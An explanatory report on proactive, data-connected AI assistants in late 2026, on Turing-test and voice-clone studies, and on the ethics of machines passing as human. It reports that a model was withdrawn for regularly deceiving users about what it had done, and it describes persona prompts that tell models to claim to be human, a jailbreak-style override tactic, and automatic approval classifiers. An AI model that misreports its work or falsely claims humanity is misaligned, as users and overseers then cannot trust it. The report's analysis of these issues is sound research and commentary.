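# Chatbots That Pass as Human, Act Unasked and Read Personal Data: The Ethical Issues

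## What kind of chatbot is this about, and does it exist yet?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever text it is given. When the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the chatbot replied only when someone wrote to it and could not read that person's email or calendar. Its worst ordinary failure was a bad answer. By late 2026, several large companies offer assistants without those limits, and the underlying models converse well enough that people can mistake them for humans. The ethical debate about such systems concerns deception, consent, the privacy of people who never chose to use them, and the harm a program can do once it sends messages and spends money.

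This report considers three properties of chatbots. A chatbot passes as human when someone in a conversation takes it for a person, whether or not anyone intended that. It is proactive when it starts conversations, makes suggestions or acts without a request for that particular step. It may also read connected data, meaning email, calendar, location, bank records and anything else a person has linked to it. A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. An email spam filter reads every message and acts on it unasked, but nobody mistakes it for a person. A chatbot that plays a character on a dating site may fool someone for an hour without access to any account.

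### Matters of degree

A chatbot can pass as human to different degrees. At the low end, it has humanlike features, such as a name, a voice, a typing delay or an expressed feeling, which can make it pleasant to use without fooling anyone. Further along, someone takes it for a person over a few messages because nothing has given them a reason to doubt it. At the far end, a person who is trying hard to tell the difference fails. Language models with a persona prompt (instructions to play a particular character) have reached that point in short typed conversations. Whether a chatbot passes also depends greatly on who is dealing with it. The owner of an assistant installed it and knows what it is, while a stranger who gets an email from it may not.

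Chatbots differ in how much personal data they can read. Some see only what a user types, some also store a memory of earlier chats, and some monitor a whole set of the user's accounts all day. A chatbot reaches another service through a connector, which may let it only read data or also change it. ChatGPT covers most of this range. Since October 2026 it has been able to search a user's iCloud mail and change calendar entries, and in the United States it can also use information from bank accounts and credit reports, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets American subscribers link bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts.

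As an example of initiative, suppose the user receives an email inviting them to speak at an event on a day when their calendar shows a family trip.

| Degree of initiative | What the software does with the invitation |
|---|---|
| Answering | Nothing, until the user asks whether the day is free |
| Suggesting | Messages the user that the date clashes with the trip |
| Drafting | Writes a polite refusal and leaves it among the user's drafts |
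| Acting after approval | Shows the user the refusal and sends it once the user agrees |
| Acting alone | Sends the refusal, which the user may discover later in a log |

*Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, distinguishes chatbots from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. In its example, a chatbot helps the user word an email, while an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply on its own.

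The scale combines two things that can vary separately: who starts the task, and whether a human looks at the result before it takes effect. Someone who orders a flight and lets the software pay has handed over a good deal of control, but the idea was still theirs. ChatGPT Pulse, introduced in September 2025, did the reverse, starting the task itself but leaving the user to decide what to do with the result. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) describes how Pulse did research without being asked and delivered updates based on the user's chats, email, calendar and other connected apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warned that users might get tips for a project they had already completed. A user can quickly dismiss a mistake like that, but if the software had acted on the same mistaken belief, it might have sent someone else a message that nobody could take back.

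### How a proactive assistant works

A language model is idle between requests. It produces text when another program hands it text, and then it stops. The initiative of a proactive assistant therefore comes from the ordinary software around the model, and the sequence is roughly this:

1. A trigger starts the process. It can be a set time, a new email or a change on a web page. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, in the account of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, can run once, repeat on a schedule, respond to an event or monitor something for changes.
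2. The software gathers material: the new email, saved notes about the user from earlier conversations (the assistant's memory), and whatever the connectors return, such as the calendar for that week.
3. It passes all this to the language model, along with the user's general instructions and a list of the tools the model may call.
4. The model's output determines what happens next. The output may amount to "nothing to do", or it may be a message for the user, or a request to a tool to send an email or fill in a form.
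5. If the designers built in a check, it comes here. A second program may block the request, or the user may have to press a button. Without a check, the action simply goes ahead.
6. The result goes back to the model, and the loop continues until the task ends.

Whether a user sees an action before it happens depends on settings they chose earlier, perhaps long before. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that these settings determine when ChatGPT can read from a connected account or act on the user's behalf. A user can set account-wide defaults before connecting any app. This is a standing permission, meaning consent given once that covers many later acts the user did not know about at the time. Some such permission is unavoidable, since an assistant that asked before every step would save no time.

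### What is on sale in late 2026

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States. Users write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It needs links to email, calendar, financial, health and smart home apps, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate for the user, keep working after the user closes the app, and make suggestions unprompted. In one of Meta's examples, Muse helps with a dinner party by turning a saved recipe video into a grocery list, proposing a menu, and taking account of the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations.

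Each Muse runs on a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer that holds the agent and the user's data and keeps them apart from other people's agents. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. The Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). SiliconANGLE adds that the Sentinel looks for a policy that already authorises the action. Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase, and that it will show a full record of what it has done and plans to do. Users choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it.

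The virtual machine is "private" only in a limited sense. It runs on Meta's infrastructure, and by default the company may use the queries people make to its models, though Axios reports that users can turn this off. Meta says it does not share conversations or the machine's data with its advertising systems. It has also announced a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta could not see inside. Until a user has that version, their Muse is better protected from other users and their agents than from Meta.

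OpenAI's dots appeared on September 29, three weeks after Muse. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot works from a separate computer in the cloud, with a browser, and can reach over 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. OpenAI presents dots as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name. At first they were available only on some of the more expensive plans, but on December 2 OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus subscription worldwide. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now also sign in to websites with saved passwords.

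OpenAI says it wants dots to act without being asked. On the Japanese version of its launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), it says their real value lies in finishing work before the user thinks to ask for it, and in the way the user would have done it. Since late October, dots have also been able to text their owners unprompted, in a test with some American subscribers. OpenAI says a dot can text only its owner and has no access to the owner's other text conversations.

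In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot takes the first two steps unasked, using its knowledge of the purchase, and seeks approval only before contacting the shop. Users set goals and define what a dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts.

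Anthropic's Claude Duet is at an earlier stage, with a research preview that opened by waitlist on October 21, 2026, for paying subscribers in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Duet sends a short brief each morning on the most important items across the user's connected apps, watches those apps during the day, and messages the user only when something needs attention. It checks with the user before it acts on their behalf. A classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable, must also approve them, and another classifier checks each message for leaks of sensitive information. Anthropic says the leak check is needed because an agent that reads email and sends messages "is constantly deciding where information should go."

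All three companies use an automatic check alongside the human one. The Sentinel and Duet's classifier can stop an action the user never wanted without tiring the user with questions. But an automatic check is only a prediction of what the user would accept, so when a company says that its assistant acts only with approval, it matters a lot whether a person or a program gave the approval.

Google has moved in the same direction with its Gemini models. In December 2025 its experimental arm, Google Labs, released CC, an agent that turns personal data from Google's Workspace apps into a daily digest, according to IndiaNIC's *Productivity Tools*. This puts CC close to Pulse, at the suggesting end of the scale. Smaller companies have also entered the market. One makes Instinct, a personal assistant that works through messaging.

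### What users report

The best evidence of benefit so far comes from technology journalists who tried dots around the time of the launch. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, gave a dot several pieces of office work. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton found dots the most impressive of the agents he had tried, according to the news site Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The insurance form is probably the most telling example, because people put off such jobs for weeks when the information is in four or five places, even though no part of the work is difficult.

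Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, describes using a dot "more and more" in the days after setting it up. Voorhees was irritated that users can have only one dot, that it can connect to only one Mac at a time, and that search does not cover its single long thread, but praised the way its access grew. A new dot starts with access only to its own computer, then requests each further permission when a task calls for it. Voorhees found these requests natural and became comfortable allowing more. This is good design by most standards, since people grant access for a purpose they can see. But these small, reasonable steps can also lead someone to give an assistant far more access than they would have agreed to on the first day.

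These are professional technology writers' first impressions after days of use. The claim that proactive assistants catch what people would have missed rests more on the companies' own examples, such as the cheaper television or an unnoticed rise in an internet bill. The claim is still plausible, because software that reads every bill will catch some things that a busy person misses. The people who gain most may be those with the least time or the most trouble keeping track.

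The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its makers and users intend. The episode is still one reason for caution, particularly about approval, because a user who was away during the work has to rely largely on the assistant's own report of it.

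Anyone with an ordinary subscription can already have a proactive, connected chatbot. Muse, dots, Duet and CC do not claim to be people when they deal with their users. Meta does say that talking to Muse "works just like messaging another person", but it markets Muse as an AI agent. A dot appears as a blue cloud, so few owners will mistake it for a person. But these chatbots also deal with other people on their users' behalf. Muse can negotiate the price of a car, and a dot can turn down a radio producer. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls the company's agents "an extension of you", and someone who receives a well-written message from one may have no reason to suspect that the user did not write it.

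## Can people still tell a chatbot from a person?

A recipient who did suspect a machine would have trouble confirming it. The best evidence comes from versions of a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In a three-party Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. Turing meant it as a test of intelligence, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether it is one. It also measures deception quite directly, because the machine succeeds only when the judge mistakes it for the person.

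### The three-party tests

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) studied two groups. The first was 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, who took part for course credit. The second was 158 people with an average age of 39 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom another judge had to pick out. The screen looked like a messaging app split down the middle. The judge wrote first in each half, messages were limited to 300 characters, and the judge had to choose after at most five minutes. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

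The two main systems tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Two weaker systems, OpenAI's older GPT-4o and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, were included for comparison. ELIZA picks out keywords and turns the user's own words into replies. In every game, the three language models received a basic instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt with instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models.

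The score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

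The benchmark is 50% because a judge who saw no difference between the two partners would have to guess, and would pick the machine half the time. Inattentive judges would also produce a score of 50%, however bad the machine was, so ELIZA served as a check. Judges picked the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so most of them were paying enough attention to catch a poor imitation.

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they noticed a difference between the model and the real person but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. GPT-4.5 was also told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. The human players had no such instructions, and might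 have done as well as the model if they had. The score therefore shows that GPT-4.5 can deceive people, but it doesn't make the model "more human" in any deep sense.

The undergraduates were better than the Prolific workers at telling every machine from a person. Knowledge they shared with the other students, such as current slang and where to get lunch on campus, may have helped. They still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

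Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute test with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to keep talking for fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% is weak evidence about the effect of time, because the model changed as well. LLaMa was in both tests, and its win rate among Prolific judges fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Extra time may have helped the judges a little, but they still did no better than guessing against GPT-5 and LLaMa.

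### What the judges asked, and what misled them

In 61% of the five-minute games, judges made small talk about the other party's day, job or similar details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the sort Turing had imagined. In 19%, the judge asked whether the other party was human.

Asking about the weather or human experience helped judges least, which makes sense because the text that models learn from is full of people describing being in love or feeling the wind on their face. The judges who did best typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a command meant to override a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few judges tried either, and it is unclear whether these tricks work or better judges just happen to use them.

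Judges most often explained their verdicts by pointing to style, such as a typo or a casual turn of phrase, but a language model can produce both on request. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the models' success to making mistakes as a person would. Ignorance is a better clue than typos. Verdicts based on someone not knowing something were among the most accurate, because a model with a vast store of facts has to pretend not to know them. This clue is still not safe, since a persona prompt can tell the model to pretend. Some judges decided ELIZA was human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

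The same instinct often failed in a Finnish experiment. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected that a model would find it hard to pass as human in Finnish, because there is much less Finnish than English text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. They recruited participants through Tampere University and used ChatGPT 5.2. Each judge typed questions, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and decided which was the person after at least three rounds. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

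In 23 rounds the judges cited colloquial Finnish as a reason for their choice, always as a sign of a human author. They were right twice, wrong fifteen times and undecided in the rest. In earlier experiments where one group of people tried to pass as members of another, language had been the most reliable giveaway. The Finnish judges did somewhat better when they asked about memories, tastes and routines, or probed for known weaknesses of language models. With only 36 verdicts, it is hard to rule out a true success rate of two in three, but the judges were wrong about colloquial language too often for chance to explain it.

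### How designers make a chatbot seem human

Companies train their assistants to be thorough, polite and well organised, and people have learned to recognise these habits. Much of a persona prompt serves to remove them. The prompt in the Finnish test instructs the model to use short answers, incomplete sentences and small hesitations. The model may forget details, dodge a question or change its mind, but it must avoid lists, textbook structure and constant friendly agreement. It must also say it is human if anyone asks.

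ChatGPT wrote that prompt itself, after the researchers described the experiment and asked for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. They added only a requirement that each answer be about as long as the human's, which removed one possible clue and may have helped the model. Bergen had concluded from the American tests that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish result weakens this conclusion, because someone still has to ask for a human character but no longer needs any skill at designing one.

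Timing also matters, because three neat paragraphs that arrive in two seconds reveal a machine. Jones and Bergen's software therefore delayed each message according to its length. Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, built a chatbot whose typing the user can watch. It types at an uneven pace, pauses before some words, and goes back to delete or replace others. A program adds these "second thoughts" at random after the language model has finished the text. Zhou and Hu told participants only that they would chat with a "partner", and made them wait 5 to 15 seconds for a connection, because a partner who is always instantly available seems like a robot.

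The version that both hesitated and corrected itself scored slightly higher for human-likeness than the plain version, at 2.9 against 2.5 on a five-point scale. The version that only hesitated scored 1.7, and users found it robotic. With only 11 participants in the analysis, none of these differences was statistically significant. One person noticed the self-corrections, took them for an attempt to mimic human behaviour and called this somewhat "creepy", which suggests that humanlike details can backfire when people notice the imitation. The persona prompt is easy to add and has much stronger evidence behind it.

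### Voices and video

In speech, a machine must also sound like a person, and it matters a great deal whether it is reading or conversing. The most convincing systems for reading are voice clones, which are synthetic copies of a particular person's voice. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested ElevenLabs, the company whose software had produced the Biden clone, by cloning the voices of 220 American speakers.

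In the first of two studies on AI voice clones, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some clips were artificial. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, yet they rarely confused two real people with similar voices. In the second study, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and labeled it real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. That is better than chance, but not reliable enough for judging whether a phone call from a relative asking for money is real. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones.

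Synthetic voices that copy nobody in particular are easier to spot than clones of real people's voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with 50 British listeners, using single sentences read aloud. In the first, listeners labelled generic AI voices as human 41% of the time, against 81% for real voices. In the second, clones replaced the generic voices, and the figures were 58% for clones and 62% for real voices. In the third, which mixed all three kinds, they were 70% for clones and 72% for real voices.

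Convincing fakes made people doubt real speakers. The first two experiments used the same human recordings, but belief that they were real fell from 81% to 62% when listeners heard good clones. However, the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips, so listeners lacked some of the clues that a phone call would offer.

Passing as human in spoken conversation was much harder for machines, at least in 2025. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking with nine voice systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for roughly 20 to 60 seconds at a time. They asked the systems to play roles, such as a friend back from a holiday, and discarded recordings in which a system gave itself away. 397 people then listened to recordings in English or Chinese and judged whether one of the speakers was human. They judged the voice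 systems to be human in 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese.

The content of the systems' speech was mostly fine, and they scored close to humans on logic and on remembering the conversation. They failed on delivery because they spoke with a mechanical rhythm, stressed the wrong words, and rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. Engineers can work on these problems, and data collection ended in September 2025, so the results may already overstate how well listeners can tell the systems from people. A fraudster can also avoid much of the problem by playing a prepared message in a cloned voice, as happened in New Hampshire.

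Results for video are mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which viewers of talking faces did only slightly better than chance, and a large study in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time. Politicians are easier to judge because viewers know how they look and talk. Participants in these studies also watched clips, which is a different task from questioning someone on a live video call.

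### Does practice or software help?

Jones and Bergen found that frequent chatbot use, knowledge of language models and age did not consistently predict how accurately people across their groups could tell a chatbot from a person. Li and colleagues did find a difference for voices. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, and the least familiar 64%. Perhaps experience helps more with voices, where the machines' faults were still obvious, than with text, where few remained. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether people can learn the strategies that worked, or improve with practice and feedback.

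Software does considerably better than people on the same text. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. GPTZero, a commercial detector, picked out the human conversation in 89% of pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%. The original human judges had been right in 55%.

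The two kinds of automatic judge have different weaknesses. GPTZero relies on statistics, chiefly how predictable the words are to a language model, and the persona prompt made little difference to its accuracy. Claude and GPT-5.5 judge by meaning, as a person would, and the persona misled them too, reducing Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59%. But both recognised ELIZA every time, whereas GPTZero, which checks for traces of modern language models, was right about ELIZA in only 59% of pairs.

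Outside an experiment, users have no matching human conversation for comparison. When GPTZero classified conversations one at a time, its accuracy dropped to 77%. If it is equally accurate with people and machines, and 10 of the 100 strangers who write to someone are chatbots, it would flag about 8 of the chatbots and about 21 of the people. A flag can be a reason to look more closely, but a user who cut off everyone flagged would mostly be cutting off people. The automatic judges were also newer than the chatbots they were judging, which may have made their task easier.

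### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and their only task was to find out which. Most people who get a message from a stranger are thinking about what it says. Deception is therefore easier outside the laboratory, probably much easier, because hardly anyone would try the judges' most effective tactics, such as typing gibberish, on a supposed human. People outside the laboratory also have no second conversation to compare with the first. In an earlier two-party test, where judges talked to one partner at a time, GPT-4o with a persona passed as human 77% of the time, although judges in that format can also err by calling everyone human.

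Because the test conversations were short, the results are a poorer guide to long relationships. Even the Finnish games, which ran for up to 100 minutes, usually included only about five questions. A chatbot that poses as a friend or lover for months has to keep its story consistent, and the other person will eventually want to meet. Jones and Bergen expect that tests lasting hours would be harder for the machines. But much ordinary contact is short, such as a booking, a complaint, a sale or an argument under a news article, and a test of five or fifteen minutes is about the right length for those.

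People who know the person being imitated are harder to fool. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that a model with an invented persona has shown only that it can pass as somebody, not as a particular person. A friend can ask about shared memories, such as what they did together last summer. The undergraduates' better scores suggest that even a little common ground helps, though plainly not enough. High stakes probably help too, since someone about to transfer money has more reason to check than a student earning course credit.

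The need to instruct a chatbot to act human protects people mainly from accidental deception. An assistant without such instructions will often give itself away, as GPT-4o did in most of its games, and greater capability does not automatically change that. This requirement does little to prevent deliberate deception. Jones told the university that prompting these models to be indistinguishable from humans is "relatively easy", and the Finnish researchers needed only a short request.

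An assistant that writes on a user's behalf passes as human neither wholly by accident nor wholly by intent. If a dot writes an email as its owner would have, the recipient sees a single message under a name they know, so they have less evidence to judge by than any judge in these experiments had.

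## When is it wrong for a machine to pass as a person?

A stranger who mistakes an AI assistant's email for its owner's writing believes something false, but has not necessarily been wronged. Audiences pay to see magic tricks, and most people forgive a friend who praises a bad haircut. Philosophers who write about deceptive machines disagree about which false beliefs matter, partly because "deception" covers several different things.

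### What people can be wrong about

A label reading "AI" corrects only one of the mistakes people can make about a chatbot, which is to take it for a person. People who know that it is a program can still be wrong about what it feels or understands, like a user who believes that a companion chatbot misses them at night. They can also be wrong about whose interests it serves or what it knows. For instance, they may confide in a friendly assistant without realising that it has already read their email.

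In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher offers a definition of deception that covers all of these. A robot deceives when it gives a signal that breaks the expectations people normally attach to such signals, and when this serves some further end, either its own or that of someone behind it. The signal can be a sentence, a facial expression or a behaviour. Danaher had machines with bodies in mind, but the definition applies equally well to chatbots.

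Some deceptions concern the outside world, such as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell a treatment. Danaher sees no need for special rules here, since what would be wrong for a doctor is wrong for the robot. Other deceptions concern the machine itself. Danaher calls it superficial state deception when a machine fakes a capacity or inner state it lacks, as a blind robot with painted-on eyes does. Hidden state deception is when a machine conceals a capacity or inner state it has, for example by looking away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording.

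Concealing access to personal data is the same kind of deception as hiding a camera. Suppose an assistant with access to a user's calendar and bank account opens a chat by asking how the week has been. A friend who asks that does not know the answer. If the assistant already has a record of a hospital appointment, the question falsely suggests that it does not know, and a user who does not mention the hospital wrongly believes they have kept the visit secret. Silence about the access would not by itself meet Danaher's definition, which requires a signal, but friendly conversation contains many such signals.

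A chatbot that passes as human gives people a false impression of what it is and hides what it can do. The other person assumes that it has a body, a past and a reputation to lose. They also have no reason to suspect abilities that people lack, such as holding thousands of conversations at once and keeping a complete record of each.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a machine can create false beliefs without anyone intending it to. Language models are a good example, because they can pick up humanlike claims from their training data without any designer asking for them. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in the Google DeepMind paper *All Too Human?*, cite an analysis of dialogues commonly used to train models. A fifth of the dialogues contained remarks that would be humanlike claims if a machine repeated them, such as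 having cried at a film.

### Faked feeling and hidden loyalty

The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes, holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling". A robot that cries or seems to worry about its owner makes the relationship look mutual when it is not. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) take a similar view in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, which grades systems by what they claim to be. A level 0 system makes no humanlike claims. A level 1 system has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine, which they think should be the standard for most uses. A level 2 system talks as if it had its own aims and lets users draw their own conclusions. A level 3 system claims emotions or a lasting self, which they consider an outright lie at present.

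Danaher disagrees, citing a view he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can look inside another mind, so people judge whether a partner loves them by what the partner says and does. Biology does not override that evidence. Some people with far less brain tissue than usual lead fairly ordinary lives, and nobody concludes that their affection is fake. Danaher argues that if a machine's behaviour is consistent and complete enough, people have good reason to treat its feelings as genuine too. His claim is about which evidence should count, and he takes no position on what is inside the machine.

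The argument is weaker for language models than for the robots Danaher had in mind. When a person says "I missed you", the words are evidence of the feeling because the feeling is usually what leads people to say them. A model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people say this, and might produce the same sentence whether or not it had any such feeling. Danaher's demand for completeness helps a little, because a companion that declares its love but does nothing else a loving person would do fails the test. But the defence covers only claims about inner states, so it doesn't excuse a chatbot that falsely claims to have grown up in Leeds, however consistently it sticks to the story.

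Danaher judges hiding much more harshly, especially in close relationships. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a sale, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Companies market companions as friends, so Danaher thinks they should accept a friend's duties. If the friendly talk is a cover for collecting data for someone else, the user has been betrayed, which is worse than the same collection by a website the user felt no attachment to. The manufacturer cannot excuse it by claiming that the robot should be loyal to the manufacturer, because the robot's shared history is with the user.

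Danaher acknowledges the irony that only someone who accepts the machine's friendship as real can call its spying a betrayal. Readers who side with Turkle can reach a similar conclusion from the law on lawyers and trustees, who owe loyalty to the people they serve without having to be their friends. Danaher mentions this argument but thinks the law currently covers too few kinds of relationship.

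### The arguments against

In May 2023 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett called in *The Atlantic* for a ban on "counterfeit people". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his description of them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted the law to forbid both making them and passing them on, as it does with forged money, and wanted their makers to face the harshest punishments that morality permits, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*. His argument has roughly four steps:

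1. People deal with strangers on the assumption that a real person is there, who can make a promise and answer for breaking it.
2. Almost anyone can now make a machine that passes for such a person online.
3. Once enough of these machines are in circulation, people can no longer rely on the assumption, even with real strangers.
4. Markets and democratic debate depend on that trust, so everyone loses, including people whom no machine has ever fooled.

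The third step has some experimental support. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, good voice clones made listeners doubt real speakers too. Dennett's conclusion that counterfeit people could destroy civilisation is much more speculative, and Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist. Correspondence survived forged letters and spam because people learned to check. But checking takes effort, and Dennett's argument explains why a deception might be wrong even if the person deceived got what they wanted.

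In *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (2024), Marchegiani argues that companies that don't tell users they are talking to a chatbot diminish those users' autonomy, meaning their ability to direct their own actions. Users often mistake such systems for people, and reasonably so. People decide what to say based on who they think is listening. A patient may tell a night nurse things they would not type into a database, and a customer may soften a complaint to keep a clerk out of trouble. If they mistake a chatbot for a person, they make these choices based on a false belief, and the company has influenced them without their knowledge.

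Tests of GPT-4.5 and other recent models have strengthened the argument's starting point. Its weaker premise is that it always matters to the speaker whether the listener is a person or a machine. This matters a lot to someone describing a miscarriage and hardly at all to someone asking when a shop closes, so the argument counts much more heavily against some undisclosed chatbots than others.

In *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), the American consumer group Public Citizen criticizes humanlike design in general, even in clearly labeled chatbots. It notes that people respond socially to machines even when they know they are dealing with machines. In one experiment, published in 2000, participants used a computer and then rated it. Those who typed their ratings into the same computer were kinder than those who used another computer or paper, though they firmly denied believing that computers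 have feelings. Public Citizen adds that companies can remove many of the features that provoke this response, such as emojis, expressed emotions and the word "I". Companies have a financial reason to keep them, because people trust a humanlike system more, use it longer and are more likely to follow its requests.

Public Citizen objects to humanlike design that adds little or no usefulness but leads people to credit a machine with human qualities. It does not object to features such as the spoken voice in a satellite navigation system, which makes the system easier to use and misleads hardly anyone. The question is therefore how much usefulness a feature adds. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of text chatbots, which found that humanlike cues had a small positive effect on users' trust,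 attitudes and behaviour. If the effect is small on average, the commercial pull that worries Public Citizen may be modest too, at least for typical users. But we can infer little from an average about lonely or ill people, who are the group's main concern.

Akbulut and colleagues explain how such harm might arise. Humanlike features encourage trust and emotional attachment, and trust is a problem when it rests on a feeling of closeness instead of on how well the system performs. Users may then reveal private information that they cannot take back, or leave decisions to the assistant. Someone in crisis may rely on an assistant that usually helps well but responds badly when they need it most. Others feel betrayed when a supposed friend suddenly produces nonsense, or feel guilty about neglecting it and give up time to meet needs it does not have. All of this can happen to users who know that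 the chatbot is not human.

Akbulut and colleagues also consider how society might change if humanlike assistants became universal. People might prefer an undemanding chatbot to difficult human company, hear only agreement with their opinions, and end up less satisfied with their social lives. The researchers call these larger risks hypothetical. They also describe the effects of humanlike AI as "often benign" and think that seeing an assistant as humanlike is unlikely to do harm by itself, so their paper is better read as an account of what to watch for than as a case for prohibition.

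### The arguments in favour

In *Ethical Aspects of Faking Emotions in Chatbots and Social Robots*, Indurkhya (2023) imagines three people who might be better off deceived. Jane, who is learning to walk again after a skiing accident, tells her rehabilitation robot that she will never walk normally. Jack, an anxious driver, asks the robot in his car what another driver's obscene gesture meant. Karen, who is in her nineties, asks her companion robot whether her test results have arrived. They have, and they show that she may have only a few weeks to live.

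Indurkhya compares several ways a robot could respond to Jane. Telling her that she was walking 10% slower than yesterday would be truthful but unhelpful. An outright lie might comfort her, but she would stop trusting the robot if she found out. Tact often works best. For example, the robot could say that her posture was 5% better than yesterday, provided it had measured that improvement. Gentle nudges can also help, though companies could use them to steer patients towards a favoured clinic. Indurkhya concludes that the right response depends on the person, the situation and the culture, and that a good robot should sometimes deceive.

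Indurkhya also gave the three cases to ChatGPT. It suggested telling Karen the truth, but it had Jack's robot claim that it "didn't quite catch" what the other driver was trying to communicate. Even this considerate answer is a hidden state deception, because the robot knew what it had seen.

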